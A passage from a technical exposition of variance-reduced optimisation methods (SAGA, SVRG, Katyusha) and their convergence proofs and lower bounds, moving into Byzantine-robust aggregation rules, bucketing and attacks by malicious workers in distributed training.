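Neither D nor H shrinks reliably on its own. In the earlier example, the two losses are ½x² + 3x and (3/2)x² − 3x, their average has its minimum at 0, and the perfect table is (3, −3). If the iterate is already at 0 but both table entries were computed at 1, the table is (4, 0), so D = 0 and H = (1 + 9)/2 = 5. SAGA's next direction is then +1 or −1, and D rises to γ². If instead the table is perfect and the iterate is at 1, the next draw replaces one entry with a gradient computed at 1, and H rises from 0 to 2.5 on average.

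A weighted sum of the two does shrink:

Φ_k = D_k + 4mγ²H_k.

With L = 3 and γ = 1/(6L) = 1/18, Φ falls from 0.123 to 0.065 on average in the first case and from 1 to 0.855 in the second.

Here is the proof. Begin with a freshly computed gradient and its distance from its value at the solution. For each sample define

ψ_j(u) = f_j(u) − f_j(x⋆) − ∇f_j(x⋆)·(u − x⋆).

Because f_j is convex, ψ_j is never negative. Because f_j is L-smooth, a gradient step of length 1/L from x lowers ψ_j by at least ‖∇ψ_j(x)‖²/(2L), and since the result can't be negative, ‖∇ψ_j(x)‖² ≤ 2Lψ_j(x). The gradient of ψ_j at x is ∇f_j(x) − ∇f_j(x⋆). Averaging over the samples makes the linear terms cancel, because ∇f(x⋆) = 0, and leaves

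A(x) = (1/m) Σ_j ‖∇f_j(x) − ∇f_j(x⋆)‖² ≤ 2L h(x). (1)

Next comes the length of the SAGA direction v = ∇f_j(x) − y_j + ȳ. Let a_j = ∇f_j(x) − ∇f_j(x⋆) be the error of the fresh gradient and b_j = y_j − ∇f_j(x⋆) the error of the stored one. The average of the b_j is ȳ, so v = a_j − (b_j − ȳ). The inequality ‖p − q‖² ≤ 2‖p‖² + 2‖q‖² separates the two parts. The b_j − ȳ are deviations from a mean, so their mean square is at most that of the b_j, which is H_k. Together with (1) this gives

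E‖v‖² ≤ 2A(x_k) + 2H_k ≤ 4L h(x_k) + 2H_k. (2)

The table changes in one entry per step. Each entry has probability 1/m of being the one, so

E[H_{k+1}] = (1 − 1/m)H_k + (1/m)A(x_k) ≤ (1 − 1/m)H_k + (2L/m) h(x_k). (3)

For the distance, expand the square after the step x_{k+1} = x_k − γv. Since v is unbiased, the cross term averages to −2γ∇f(x_k)·(x_k − x⋆). Strong convexity makes the inner product at least h(x_k) + (μ/2)D_k. With (2) for the last term,

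E[D_{k+1}] ≤ (1 − γμ)D_k − (2γ − 4Lγ²) h(x_k) + 2γ²H_k. (4)

The last term of (4) is the noise that the old table entries cause, and it is why D alone can grow. Now add 4mγ² times (3). The table's own decay contributes −4γ²H_k, which pays for the 2γ²H_k in (4) and leaves 2γ²H_k to spare. The weight has to be proportional to m because the table recovers by only 1/m per step. The result is

E[Φ_{k+1}] ≤ (1 − γμ)D_k + (1 − 1/(2m)) · 4mγ²H_k − (2γ − 12Lγ²) h(x_k).

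At γ = 1/(6L) the last bracket is exactly zero. What remains is

E[Φ_{k+1}] ≤ (1 − ρ)Φ_k, with ρ = min{μ/(6L), 1/(2m)}.

The first part of ρ is how fast the iterate can approach x⋆, and the second is how fast the table can be updated. Once m exceeds 3κ, the table is slower, so better conditioning no longer improves the bound.

For strongly convex f, this rate is always better than the 1/(6(m + κ)) of Defazio and colleagues, and the step size does not depend on μ. L-smoothness bounds the loss gap by (L/2)Φ_k, so the last iterate's loss gap also becomes small. However, (L/2)Φ can start as large as (κ + m/9) times the initial loss gap, so reducing the loss gap by a given factor can take more passes than reducing Φ by that factor. For m = 10⁶ and κ = 10⁴, shrinking Φ by a factor of a million takes about 28 passes after the initial one, while guaranteeing the same reduction in the loss gap takes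 about 51. SVRG's theorem guarantees that reduction in 40 passes.

Each assumption enters at one or two identifiable places:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
| --- | --- |
| Every f_j is convex | ψ_j ≥ 0, hence (1) |
| Every f_j is L-smooth | the size of the decrease in ψ_j, hence (1) |
| The average f is μ-strongly convex | the factor 1 − γμ in (4) |
| Draws are uniform and independent | the unbiased direction in (4), and the 1/m in (3) |

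The general theorem of Gorbunov and colleagues also assumes an unbiased direction, a bound like (2) and a recursion like (3), but it allows an extra constant in both the bound and the recursion. Plain SGD satisfies these assumptions with a nonzero constant, 2σ⋆², which causes its error floor. For SAGA and loopless SVRG, both constants are zero unless the gradients of individual samples are themselves noisy. Gorbunov and colleagues analyse SAGA with such gradients and find that an error floor returns, in proportion to the extra noise.

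### Counting gradients

The table compares how many passes over the data each method needs to reduce the loss gap from 1 to ε, with m = 10⁶ samples and κ = 10⁴. It uses the orders of growth that Gower and colleagues list, converted to counts of sample gradients: mκ log(1/ε) for gradient descent, κ/ε for SGD and (m + κ) log(1/ε) for variance reduction.

| Target ε | Gradient descent | SGD | SVRG or SAGA |
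| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻¹ | 23,000 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻² | 46,000 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 10⁻³ | 69,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 138,000 | 10,000 | 14 |

These figures leave out constant factors, which for variance reduction are between two and four by the theorems above. The SGD column also leaves out a term of order σ⋆²/(με), which can dominate when the sample gradients at the minimum are large. Including these would not change how the methods scale. The figure for gradient descent grows with mκ, while the one for variance reduction grows with m + κ. Both are proportional to log(1/ε), whereas the figure for SGD is proportional to 1/ε.

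The comparison with gradient descent can overstate the advantage of variance reduction, because the methods depend on different smoothness constants. Gradient descent depends on the constant of the average f, whereas SVRG and SAGA depend on the largest constant among the individual f_j, which can be up to m times larger. *Lower Complexity Bounds of Finite-Sum Optimization Problems* (Han, Xie and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes the two constants with an extreme example in which sample j's loss is half the square of the jth coordinate. Each f_j has constant 1, but their average has constant 1/m. With as many coordinates as samples, the average has the same curvature in every direction, so gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step of size m, which takes one pass over the data. The bound for SAGA is still of order m log(1/ε). When the constants differ between samples, Gower and colleagues recommend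 drawing each sample with probability proportional to its constant, which replaces the largest constant in the rate with the mean.

### When SGD is still faster

In the table, SGD needs fewer sample gradients than SVRG and SAGA until ε falls to about 0.0015. SGD's count does not depend on m, so a larger dataset moves the crossover to smaller errors. During the first pass over the data, only SGD takes any steps, because SVRG's first full gradient and SAGA's initial gradient table each require m sample gradients.

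On a logistic regression problem with 8,124 samples, Gower and colleagues found SGD competitive with SAG and SVRG throughout the first ten passes over the data. Starting with a pass of SGD, as Johnson and Zhang did, leaves the linear rate unchanged but makes the constant in front of it depend much less on m. However, the user then also has to tune a step size for the SGD phase. If SVRG computes its reference gradient on a growing batch, it can have a sublinear guarantee that doesn't depend on m for the early phase and a linear guarantee for the later phase.

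Stopping after one pass is also sensible if the goal is accuracy on new data. SGD's first pass uses every sample once, so it makes direct progress on the expected loss over the whole population. According to Gower and colleagues, variance reduction can improve the constants in the test-error rate but not the rate itself.

*Dimension-Free Iteration Complexity of Finite Sum Optimization Problems* (2016) proves that any algorithm that learns about the objective one sample at a time needs at least m queries, or one pass over the data, when ε is sufficiently small. This is because a sample the algorithm hasn't queried could still move the minimum.

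### Acceleration and lower bounds

Nesterov's accelerated gradient method uses momentum to reduce gradient descent's factor κ to √κ. The same momentum does not generally work in a stochastic method. Allen-Zhu (2016) explains in *Katyusha* that the weight on each past gradient in an accelerated method grows during the run, so a single inaccurate gradient keeps pushing the iterates the wrong way.

Katyusha repairs this by tying the iterates to SVRG's reference point w. It keeps two sequences, y and z, and computes each SVRG direction v at the mixture

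x = τz + ½w + (½ − τ)y, with τ = min{√(m/κ), ½}.

It then sets y ← x − v/(3L) and z ← z − v/(3τL). The sequence z takes the longer steps and supplies the momentum. The weight of one half on w acts, in Allen-Zhu's description, like a magnet. It keeps x near the point where SVRG's correction is accurate, and so limits the noise that momentum would otherwise pile up. The method needs

(m + √(mκ)) log(1/ε)

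sample gradients, up to a constant. For m = 10⁶ and κ = 10⁴ this is no improvement, since √(mκ) is 10⁵ and m dominates either way. With κ = 10⁸, as might result from very weak regularisation, m + κ is about 1.0 × 10⁸ and m + √(mκ) is 1.1 × 10⁷, nine times smaller. For merely convex objectives Katyusha needs of order m log(1/ε) + √(mL/ε).

SAGA also has accelerated versions. Defazio (2016), in *A Simple Practical Accelerated Method for Finite Sums*, evaluates the sample's gradient at the point where the step ends instead of where it starts. This allows much larger steps and reaches the accelerated rate when every f_j is smooth and strongly convex. Each step requires solving a small problem for one sample, which takes a few Newton iterations in one variable for logistic regression. Zhou (2018), in *Direct Acceleration of SAGA using Sampled Negative Momentum*, uses ordinary gradients and pulls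 each step towards the drawn sample's own table point. This method computes up to four sample gradients per step, compared with one for SAGA. Its parameters depend on μ, and Zhou cites a proof that the accelerated rate cannot be reached without knowing μ.

The rate √(mκ) cannot be beaten when κ is larger than m. Agarwal and Bottou gave the first such result in *A Lower Bound for the Optimization of Finite Sums* (2014), but an erratum restricts it to deterministic algorithms, so it does not cover SVRG, SAGA or any other method that samples at random. Woodworth and Srebro extended it to randomised algorithms in 2016. Xie, Luo and Zhang proved a slightly stronger version in *A General Analysis Framework of Lower Complexity Bounds for Finite-Sum Optimization* (2019), which matches the rate of Defazio's method exactly.

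Xie and colleagues build their hard problem from Nesterov's classical one, a quadratic whose coordinates form a chain, so that each gradient reveals only the next link. They divide the links among the m samples, so an algorithm that draws samples at random needs about m draws to hit the one that reveals the next link. Spreading the links also lowers the condition number of the average to about κ/m, so the algorithm has to follow about √(κ/m) links for each constant-factor gain in accuracy. Multiplying the two gives about √(mκ) draws.

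Han and colleagues report that the best lower bound for κ below m is m log(1/ε)/(1 + log(m/κ)). For m = 10⁶ and κ = 10⁴, this is between five and six times lower than m log(1/ε). They also report that the bound rises from √(mκ) to m^(3/4)√κ when the smoothness condition holds only on average over the samples. Gower and colleagues note that methods for non-convex f_j with a strongly convex average attain this higher bound.

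All the fast rates assume that the algorithm can identify the sample it has drawn and return to it. *On the Complexity of Minimizing Convex Finite Sums Without Using the Indices* (2020) studies algorithms that receive gradients of random samples without their identities. For m samples, these algorithms need at least on the order of m² queries, up to logarithmic factors, or about 10¹² for a million samples. SAGA could not keep its table in that setting, and SVRG could not compute the old gradient of the sample it has just drawn.

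### Non-convex objectives

Without convexity there is no general guarantee of reaching a minimum, and the usual goal is a point where ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε. The assumptions shrink to L-smoothness of every f_j and a lower bound on f. Reddi, Sra and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Incremental Method for Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that SAGA with the step γ = 1/(3Lm^(2/3)) satisfies

E‖∇f(x_a)‖² ≤ 12Lm^(2/3) [f(x_0) − f(x⋆)]/K,

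where K is the number of steps and x_a is a uniformly random iterate. Their version draws two samples per step, one for the direction and one for the table update. The proof again tracks a pair of quantities, but the distance to the solution is useless here, so it combines the loss with the average squared distance between the iterate and the table points.

The resulting count is m + m^(2/3)/ε², and SVRG has the same order. Gradient descent needs m/ε², and SGD needs 1/ε⁴ if the sample gradients are bounded. Recursive estimators, which build each estimate from the previous one, reduce the count to m + √m/ε². Han and colleagues list a matching lower bound for the wider class of problems in which smoothness holds only on average over the samples. If every f_j is L-smooth, as assumed here, the lower bound they list is weaker and leaves room for a faster method. For a million samples, with L and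 all other constants set to 1, the counts are:

| Target ε | Gradient descent | SGD | SVRG or SAGA | Recursive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| 0.001 | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ |

SGD's advantage at low accuracy is much larger than in the convex case. The theorem also uses a tiny step size, 1/(30,000L) for m = 10⁶, compared with 1/(6L) in the convex proof.

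SAGA with periodic restarts can converge linearly to the global minimum on some non-convex problems. Reddi and colleagues show this when f(x) − f(x⋆) ≤ τ‖∇f(x)‖² for all x, a condition that makes every stationary point a global minimum but does not require convexity. The method needs on the order of (m + Lτm^(2/3)) log(1/ε) sample gradients.

### The unbiased update

The convergence proofs for SVRG and SAGA both rely on unbiased updates, and robust aggregation breaks this assumption. If n honest workers each send a SAGA direction and the server averages them, the average is still unbiased and the proof still holds. A robust aggregator does not preserve the mean, even when nobody attacks. For example, the median of 0, 0 and 3 is 0, while their mean is 1.

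If the aggregated direction has mean ∇f(x) + e instead of ∇f(x), the cross term in the distance recursion gains an extra −2γ e·(x − x⋆). A smaller step γ suppresses noise, which enters the recursion multiplied by γ². It does not help with this extra term, which shrinks in proportion to γ, just as the progress per step does.

Biased methods can still converge linearly. SAG and Zhou's accelerated SAGA both use biased directions, but the bias vanishes as the iterates and the table converge. A robust aggregator's bias vanishes only if the differences between honest messages shrink to zero and the aggregator bounds the error attackers can cause by the spread of those messages.

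## How honest noise limits a robust aggregator

A single attacker can move the plain average anywhere, so the server needs a rule whose output a minority of bad vectors cannot move far. Four such rules are in common use.

### Four aggregation rules

- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the ordinary median of the n received values in each coordinate separately.
- The **trimmed mean** also treats each coordinate separately. It drops the δn largest and the δn smallest values and averages the rest.
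- The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. In one dimension it is the ordinary median.
- **Krum** returns one of the received vectors. It gives each vector a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − δn − 2 nearest neighbours, and picks the vector with the lowest score.

The rules can give different results even on simple inputs. Suppose three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values in every coordinate are zero.

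Krum computes the distance between every pair of vectors, so its computation grows with n². The geometric median has no closed formula, so servers approximate it by iteration. Wu and colleagues point out that Krum requires the number of attackers in advance, while the two medians do not. The trimmed mean also requires that number.

### Ten workers, three of them malicious

Take a model with one parameter and seven honest workers who send the gradients −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their mean is 1, so the server should decrease x. Three attackers each send −3, the lowest honest value. The ten sorted messages are

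−3, −3, −3, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5,

and the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, at −0.5. The sign is wrong, so the server increases x and the loss goes up.

If the honest deviations from the mean are ten times smaller, the honest workers send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The attackers again copy the lowest value, 0.6. The median is then 0.85, and the step is nearly right.

| Rule | Original spread | Spread shrunk tenfold |
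| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest mean (the target) | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | −0.2 | 0.88 |
| Median | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.75 | 0.825 |
| Krum | −3 | 0.6 |

Every error in the last column is exactly one tenth of the error beside it. The two columns have the same share of attackers using the same strategy, and differ only in the honest spread.

The plain average does better than the robust rules here because the attackers' messages are designed to look honest. If the attackers send −1,000 each instead, the average drops to −299.3 and the median stays at −0.5. Whatever the three attackers send, the median of these ten messages lies between −0.5 and 2.5. This guarantee holds even if the server cannot identify the attackers, as when it receives four identical messages of −3 and only one is honest.

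If the server uses ∇f(x) + e in place of the gradient, where e is the aggregation error, a small enough step still lowers the loss whenever ‖e‖ < ‖∇f(x)‖. Once the gradient has shrunk to the size of the error, attackers can stop further progress. For a μ-strongly convex f, this can happen at a distance of up to ‖e‖/μ from the minimizer.

### Defining a robust aggregator

Classical robust statistics mostly studied how many bad inputs an estimator could withstand before its output became arbitrary. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that training also needs a bound on the output's error, and propose a definition that covers both. The version below, from *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022), is slightly more permissive.

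Let v_1, …, v_n be the messages, of which at most δn are malicious, and let v̄ be the mean of the honest ones. Let ρ² be an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest messages, averaged over all honest pairs. A rule with output v̂ is a robust aggregator with constant c if

E‖v̂ − v̄‖² ≤ cδρ².

If there are no attackers, δ is zero and the rule has to return the exact average. If all honest messages are identical, ρ is zero and the rule has to return their common value.

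When the honest workers draw samples independently from the same data, ρ² equals 2σ², twice the sampling noise. Differences between the workers' data increase ρ². In the ten-worker example, ρ² is 14 and δ is 0.3, so δρ² is 4.2, about twice the median's squared error of 2.25.

A rule is "agnostic" if it meets the bound without knowing ρ². This matters for variance reduction, which makes the honest spread fall during training, because an agnostic rule automatically becomes more accurate as the spread falls. Karimireddy and colleagues' centred clipping is not agnostic, because the right choice of its clipping length τ depends on the spread. The rule starts from a guess, usually the previous round's output, limits each message's distance from that guess to τ, and averages the results. Their proof gives c = 4,000 for δ up to 0.1, which is far too large to be a useful prediction, but the rule did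 well in their experiments.

### The error that no rule can avoid

No rule that uses only one round of messages can improve on the factor δρ² by more than a constant factor. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that the server cannot tell apart.

Suppose that up to 10 of 100 workers may be malicious, and that ρ = 1. The server receives ninety-five messages of 0 and five of 3.16. There are two explanations:

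- All 100 workers are honest, and five of them happened to draw unusual samples. The honest mean is 0.158.
- The five are attackers imitating such a draw. The honest mean is 0.

The messages are the same in both cases, so the server must give the same answer, and any answer is at least 0.079 away from one of the two means. In general, a fraction δ/2 of the workers sends the unusual value ρ/√δ, so the two means differ by ρ√δ/2 and the squared error is at least δρ²/16 in one of the two cases.

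A better aggregation rule can't overcome this limit, because the messages don't contain the information it would need. The server can also compare each worker's messages across rounds, but attackers can accumulate small distortions over the same rounds.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, derive an exact limit in a similar way. They measure the honest spread by V, the average squared distance of the honest messages from their own mean, which is at most ρ²/2. They also require the bound to hold for every set of messages, not only on average. Suppose that seven of ten workers send 0 and three send 1. If the seven are the honest ones, V is zero and the rule has to output 0. But the three ones and four of the zeros could also be the honest group. Their mean is 3/7, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 9/49, which is 0.75 times that group's V of 12/49. In general,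 no rule can guarantee a squared error below

δ/(1 − 2δ) × V.

This limit grows without bound as δ approaches one half.

The construction with 100 workers depends on rare, extreme honest messages. If every honest message always lies within a known distance ρ of a known point, the server can move any message farther away than that to distance ρ and then average. The attackers control only a share δ of that average, so they can move it by at most 2δρ. The squared error is of order δ²ρ², which is much smaller than δρ² when δ is small. The theorems usually assume only bounded variance, which allows occasional extreme gradients.

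### The geometric-median bound

Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound for the geometric median that separates sampling noise from data heterogeneity:

E‖v̂ − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ C²(σ² + ζ²), with C = (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ).

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let a be any fixed point, d_i = ‖v_i − a‖ its distance from message i, and r = ‖v̂ − a‖ its distance from the geometric median.

1. For each malicious message, the triangle inequality gives ‖v̂ − v_i‖ ≥ d_i − r.
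2. For each honest message, use it the other way round: ‖v̂ − v_i‖ ≥ r − d_i.
3. Add up all n inequalities. There are (1 − δ)n honest messages and δn malicious ones, so

 Σ_i ‖v̂ − v_i‖ ≥ (1 − 2δ)n·r + Σ_malicious d_i − Σ_honest d_i.

4. The geometric median minimises the total distance to the messages, so its total is no larger than the total from a:

 Σ_i ‖v̂ − v_i‖ ≤ Σ_malicious d_i + Σ_honest d_i.

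5. Combine steps 3 and 4. The malicious distances cancel, which leaves

 (1 − 2δ)n·r ≤ 2 Σ_honest d_i.

6. Divide by (1 − 2δ)n. The sum over the (1 − δ)n honest messages becomes an average, and r is at most C times the average honest distance.
7. Square both sides. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so r² is at most C² times the average honest squared distance. Now set a = ∇f(x) and take expectations. The average of the expected squared distances is σ² + ζ², which gives the bound.

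Attackers gain nothing by sending enormous vectors because, in step 5, a malicious distance adds the same amount to both sides, however large it is.

In their experiments Wu and colleagues used 50 honest workers and 20 malicious ones. With δ = 20/70,

C = (10/7)/(3/7) = 10/3,

so C² is about 11.1. If the workers' data are alike and the sampling noise has variance 0.09, the expected squared error is at most 1. At a variance of 0.0009 it is at most 0.01, against the same 20 attackers.

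The bound can be much larger than the actual error. In an example with 70 workers, 34 honest workers send 0, 16 honest workers send 1, and all 20 attackers send 1. The median is 1, because 36 messages are 1, while the honest mean is 0.32. The error of 0.68 is 1.56 times the average honest distance from that mean. The bound is 3.33 times that distance, about twice the actual error. In the ten-worker example, the bound is 7 and the actual error is 1.5.

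Servers compute the geometric median only approximately. If the total distance is within ε of its minimum, the main term in Wu and colleagues' guarantee doubles, and the guarantee gains an extra term of 2ε²/((1 − 2δ)n)². They used ε = 10⁻⁵, which makes the extra term negligible.

### Rules whose error does not vanish with the attackers

As δ goes to zero, C approaches 2 and C² approaches 4. The geometric-median bound is therefore no better than 4(σ² + ζ²) even when every worker is honest, but the definition of a robust aggregator requires the error to vanish. The medians and Krum fail to meet the definition for this reason. Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean meets this definition.

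Their argument compares the sum of the (1 − 2δ)n values that the trimmed mean keeps with the sum of the (1 − δ)n honest values. Subtracting the honest mean from every value makes the honest deviations sum to zero. The two sums then differ in at most 3δn terms, which are up to δn malicious values that survived the trimming and up to 2δn honest values that did not. Each surviving malicious value lies between discarded honest values on both sides, so it is no further from the honest mean than one of them. The squared error is therefore at most 6δ(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)² × V, which goes to zero with δ.

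The table gives the guaranteed squared error as a multiple of V. The first four rows and the limit come from Allouah and colleagues. The fifth row comes from *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026). Its rule, which is related to centred clipping, comes closer to the limit but requires δ below one third.

| Rule | δ = 1% | δ = 10% | δ = 20/70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
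| Geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.29 | 4 |
| Limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The choice of rule makes a large difference when attackers are rare and a smaller one when they are common. The guaranteed error in every row is a multiple of V, so cutting the honest variance by a factor of 100 cuts the error by the same factor.

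### Errors without any attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues give two simple examples in which a median is wrong although nobody attacks.

In the first example, every worker is honest and sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. If the number of workers is odd, the median is always +1 or −1, and so is Krum's output. With 1,000,001 workers, the average would very likely be within a few thousandths of 0, while the median would still be off by 1.

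The running example from the SVRG section behaves the same way. At the minimum, its two sample gradients are +3 and −3. The median of any odd number of workers is then +3 or −3 with equal probability, like the gradient of a single worker, so adding workers does not help. If the workers send SVRG directions with a reference point at 0.1, each message is +0.1 or −0.1, and the median is off by 0.1 instead of 3.

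In the second example the noise is continuous but skewed. The messages have density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Their median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. As the number of workers grows, the sample median converges to this value rather than to the mean of 1.5. The long right tail contributes a lot to the mean, but it affects the median only through the number of messages in it, not their size.

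This bias can affect real training. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 16 honest workers, using one sample per gradient. Each class was half as common as the previous one, so the two most common classes supplied about 75% of the samples. Gradients from the same class resemble each other. With the medians and Krum, accuracy stopped at about 75% because the model learned only those two classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

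### Bucketing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, repair the medians and Krum by adding a step before aggregation. The server shuffles the messages at random, divides them into buckets of s messages, averages each bucket, and applies the aggregation rule to the averages.

Averaging within buckets of size s divides the honest spread ρ² by s. But one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket, so the malicious share can rise from δ to as much as sδ. Suppose 99 honest workers send ±1 noise and one worker is malicious. Without bucketing, the geometric-median bound on the squared error is 4.1. With buckets of ten, each honest average has variance 0.1 and at most one of the ten buckets is corrupted, so the bound becomes 5.1 × 0.1, or about 0.5.

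Karimireddy and colleagues set s to about δ_max/δ, where δ_max is the largest malicious share that the underlying rule can withstand. This reduces the spread to about δρ²/δ_max. A median's error is a constant times the spread, so the total error is of order δρ², as the definition requires. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor equal to the number of parameters, which they suspect is an artefact of how they measure noise. Allouah and colleagues' bound for the plain coordinate-wise median does not have this factor.

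The next table shows test accuracy on MNIST with and without buckets of two. In both experiments the workers held different digits, which widens the spread of the honest workers' messages. The first experiment had 20 honest workers and classes of unequal size. The second had 25 workers, including five attackers who all copied the messages of one honest worker.

| Rule | No attackers | With buckets | Copying attack | With buckets |
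| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Buckets of two helped every robust rule, but none beat the plain average, because the attackers only copied messages from honest workers. When the workers' data were alike, all the rules scored between 90% and 93% under the same attack, even without buckets.

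Bucketing is risky when there are many attackers. With ten workers and three attackers, a random division into five pairs puts the attackers in three different pairs with probability 2/3. They then control a majority of the buckets and can move the median as far as they like, whereas the plain median of the same ten messages must stay between −0.5 and 2.5. Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing for this reason and propose a deterministic alternative, in which the server replaces each message by the average of its (1 − δ)n nearest neighbours, including itself, before applying the rule. They prove that this brings the medians and Krum to an error of order δV for any δ below one half. The server must compute the distance between every pair of messages, as it does for Krum.

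### Larger batches

Workers can also use larger batches to reduce the spread before they send anything. Unlike bucketing, this does not raise the malicious share. It also largely removes the bias in the ±1 example, since an average of 100 such draws is typically about 0.1 from zero.

Shrinking the spread tenfold, as in the ten-worker example, requires a variance 100 times smaller and therefore a batch of 100. Each further tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the work per round by another 100, until the batch covers the worker's whole dataset. SVRG and SAGA avoid this increase in work. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, describe the effect of variance reduction on attackers as "less space to hide in the noise".

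## Attacks spread over many rounds, and worker momentum as a defence

A robust aggregator limits the damage attackers can do in one round, but training takes thousands of rounds, and attackers can push in the same direction in every one.

### How small shifts add up

Suppose that in each round the server's direction has a random error of typical size 1, and that attackers add the same shift of 0.1. The shift is too small to detect in a single round. But the random errors partly cancel, so after 10,000 rounds they add up to only about 100, while the shifts add up to 1,000.

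*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced an attack that exploits this effect. The attackers shifted every message in the same direction, but kept it within the ordinary spread of honest messages. The defences of the time examined each round separately, so they accepted these messages. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, fell by 50%. When all workers have similar data, the attackers don't need to see the honest workers' data, because they can estimate the mean and spread of the honest messages from their own samples.

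*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) examines the direction of the aggregated vector instead of its distance from the true gradient. A step lowers the loss only if the aggregated vector has a positive inner product with the true gradient, which a bound on the distance does not ensure. Near a minimum the gradient shrinks but the sampling noise does not, so attackers can eventually reverse the step, as happened in the ten-worker example. In the paper's main demonstration, 11 or 12 of 25 workers were malicious, which is close to the most that any rule can withstand.

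On a quadratic with curvature μ, a constant shift e in the gradient leaves the loss e²/(2μ) above its minimum. A robust aggregator allows e² to be as large as cδρ², which is 2cδσ² when the workers' data are alike. Attackers can therefore keep the loss as much as cδσ²/μ above its minimum for as long as training runs.

### Methods that ignore who sent what

A better memoryless rule cannot remove this floor. Karimireddy and colleagues call an algorithm permutation-invariant if shuffling the gradients among the workers differently in each round doesn't change its output. The medians, the trimmed mean and Krum give permutation-invariant algorithms when workers send plain stochastic gradients. So does a server that keeps a running average of its own past directions, because that average doesn't record which worker sent which gradient.

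Their theorem covers every permutation-invariant algorithm. If the number of attackers δn is at least 4(1 + log K), there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the algorithm's expected loss after K rounds is still above the minimum by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ.

The proof extends the one-round bound. It constructs two situations that produce the same messages in every round, apart from who sends them. Take 1,000 workers, of whom up to 60 may be malicious, with σ = μ = 1:

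- All workers are honest, and the loss is ½x² − 0.1x. A worker's stochastic gradient is x − 10 with probability 1% and x otherwise. The minimum is at 0.1.
- The loss is ½x², and honest workers always send x. In each round, some of the 60 attackers send x − 10, as many as would have drawn it by chance in the all-honest case. The minimum is at 0.

About ten messages per round are unusual in both cases, so a permutation-invariant algorithm produces the same output. Any output is at least 0.05 away from one of the two minima. A server that tracked senders could tell the cases apart. After 100 rounds, it would have received the unusual message about 1,000 times, from about 630 different workers if everyone is honest and from the same 60 if not.

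The condition on δn matters for small systems. The proof covers about 1.2 million rounds with sixty attackers, but not even one round with three attackers among ten workers, because honest workers would too often draw a larger number of unusual gradients than the attackers could imitate. Karimireddy and colleagues also write that attackers can make history-free rules "diverge", but for a fixed μ the theorem proves just an error floor, which grows without limit only as μ goes to zero. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, likewise take the theorem as a reason to use history, but do not conclude that every history-free method fails on every problem.

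Tracking senders helps only if the attackers stay the same. If different workers can turn malicious in each round, as Xie and colleagues allow, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names.

### SAGA workers and the theorem

The theorem does not cover a server that takes the geometric median of SAGA directions. The server keeps no state between rounds, but each worker stores a table of past gradients. Shuffling the fresh gradients among the workers would put them in different tables and change the messages of later rounds. The whole algorithm is therefore not permutation-invariant, although the server's rule is.

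The theorem also assumes fresh noise in every round, while SAGA needs a finite sum. The hard example can be rewritten as a finite sum in which every worker stores 100 samples, one with loss ½x² − 10x and 99 with loss ½x². SGD workers still send x − 10 one time in a hundred, so the error floor remains. Every sample's gradient changes by the same amount between two points, so SVRG's correction is exact and each SVRG worker sends x − 0.1 with no noise. In the other situation, 940 honest workers all send exactly x, and a median returns x whatever the 60 attackers do. SAGA workers differ a little at first, because their table entries have different ages, but these differences vanish as the iterates settle.

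Success on one hard example doesn't prove convergence in general, but there is a positive result for Byrd-SAGA, which combines SAGA workers with a geometric-median server. In the comparison of methods by Gorbunov and colleagues, its error floor depends on ζ² but not on σ². SAGA helps only by reducing the noise that hides the attackers, and does nothing to identify them.

### Averaging each worker's gradients

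Worker momentum is the main rival way to shrink that noise. Each honest worker i keeps a running average of its stochastic gradients g_i and sends the average to the server:

m_i ← (1 − α)m_i + αg_i.

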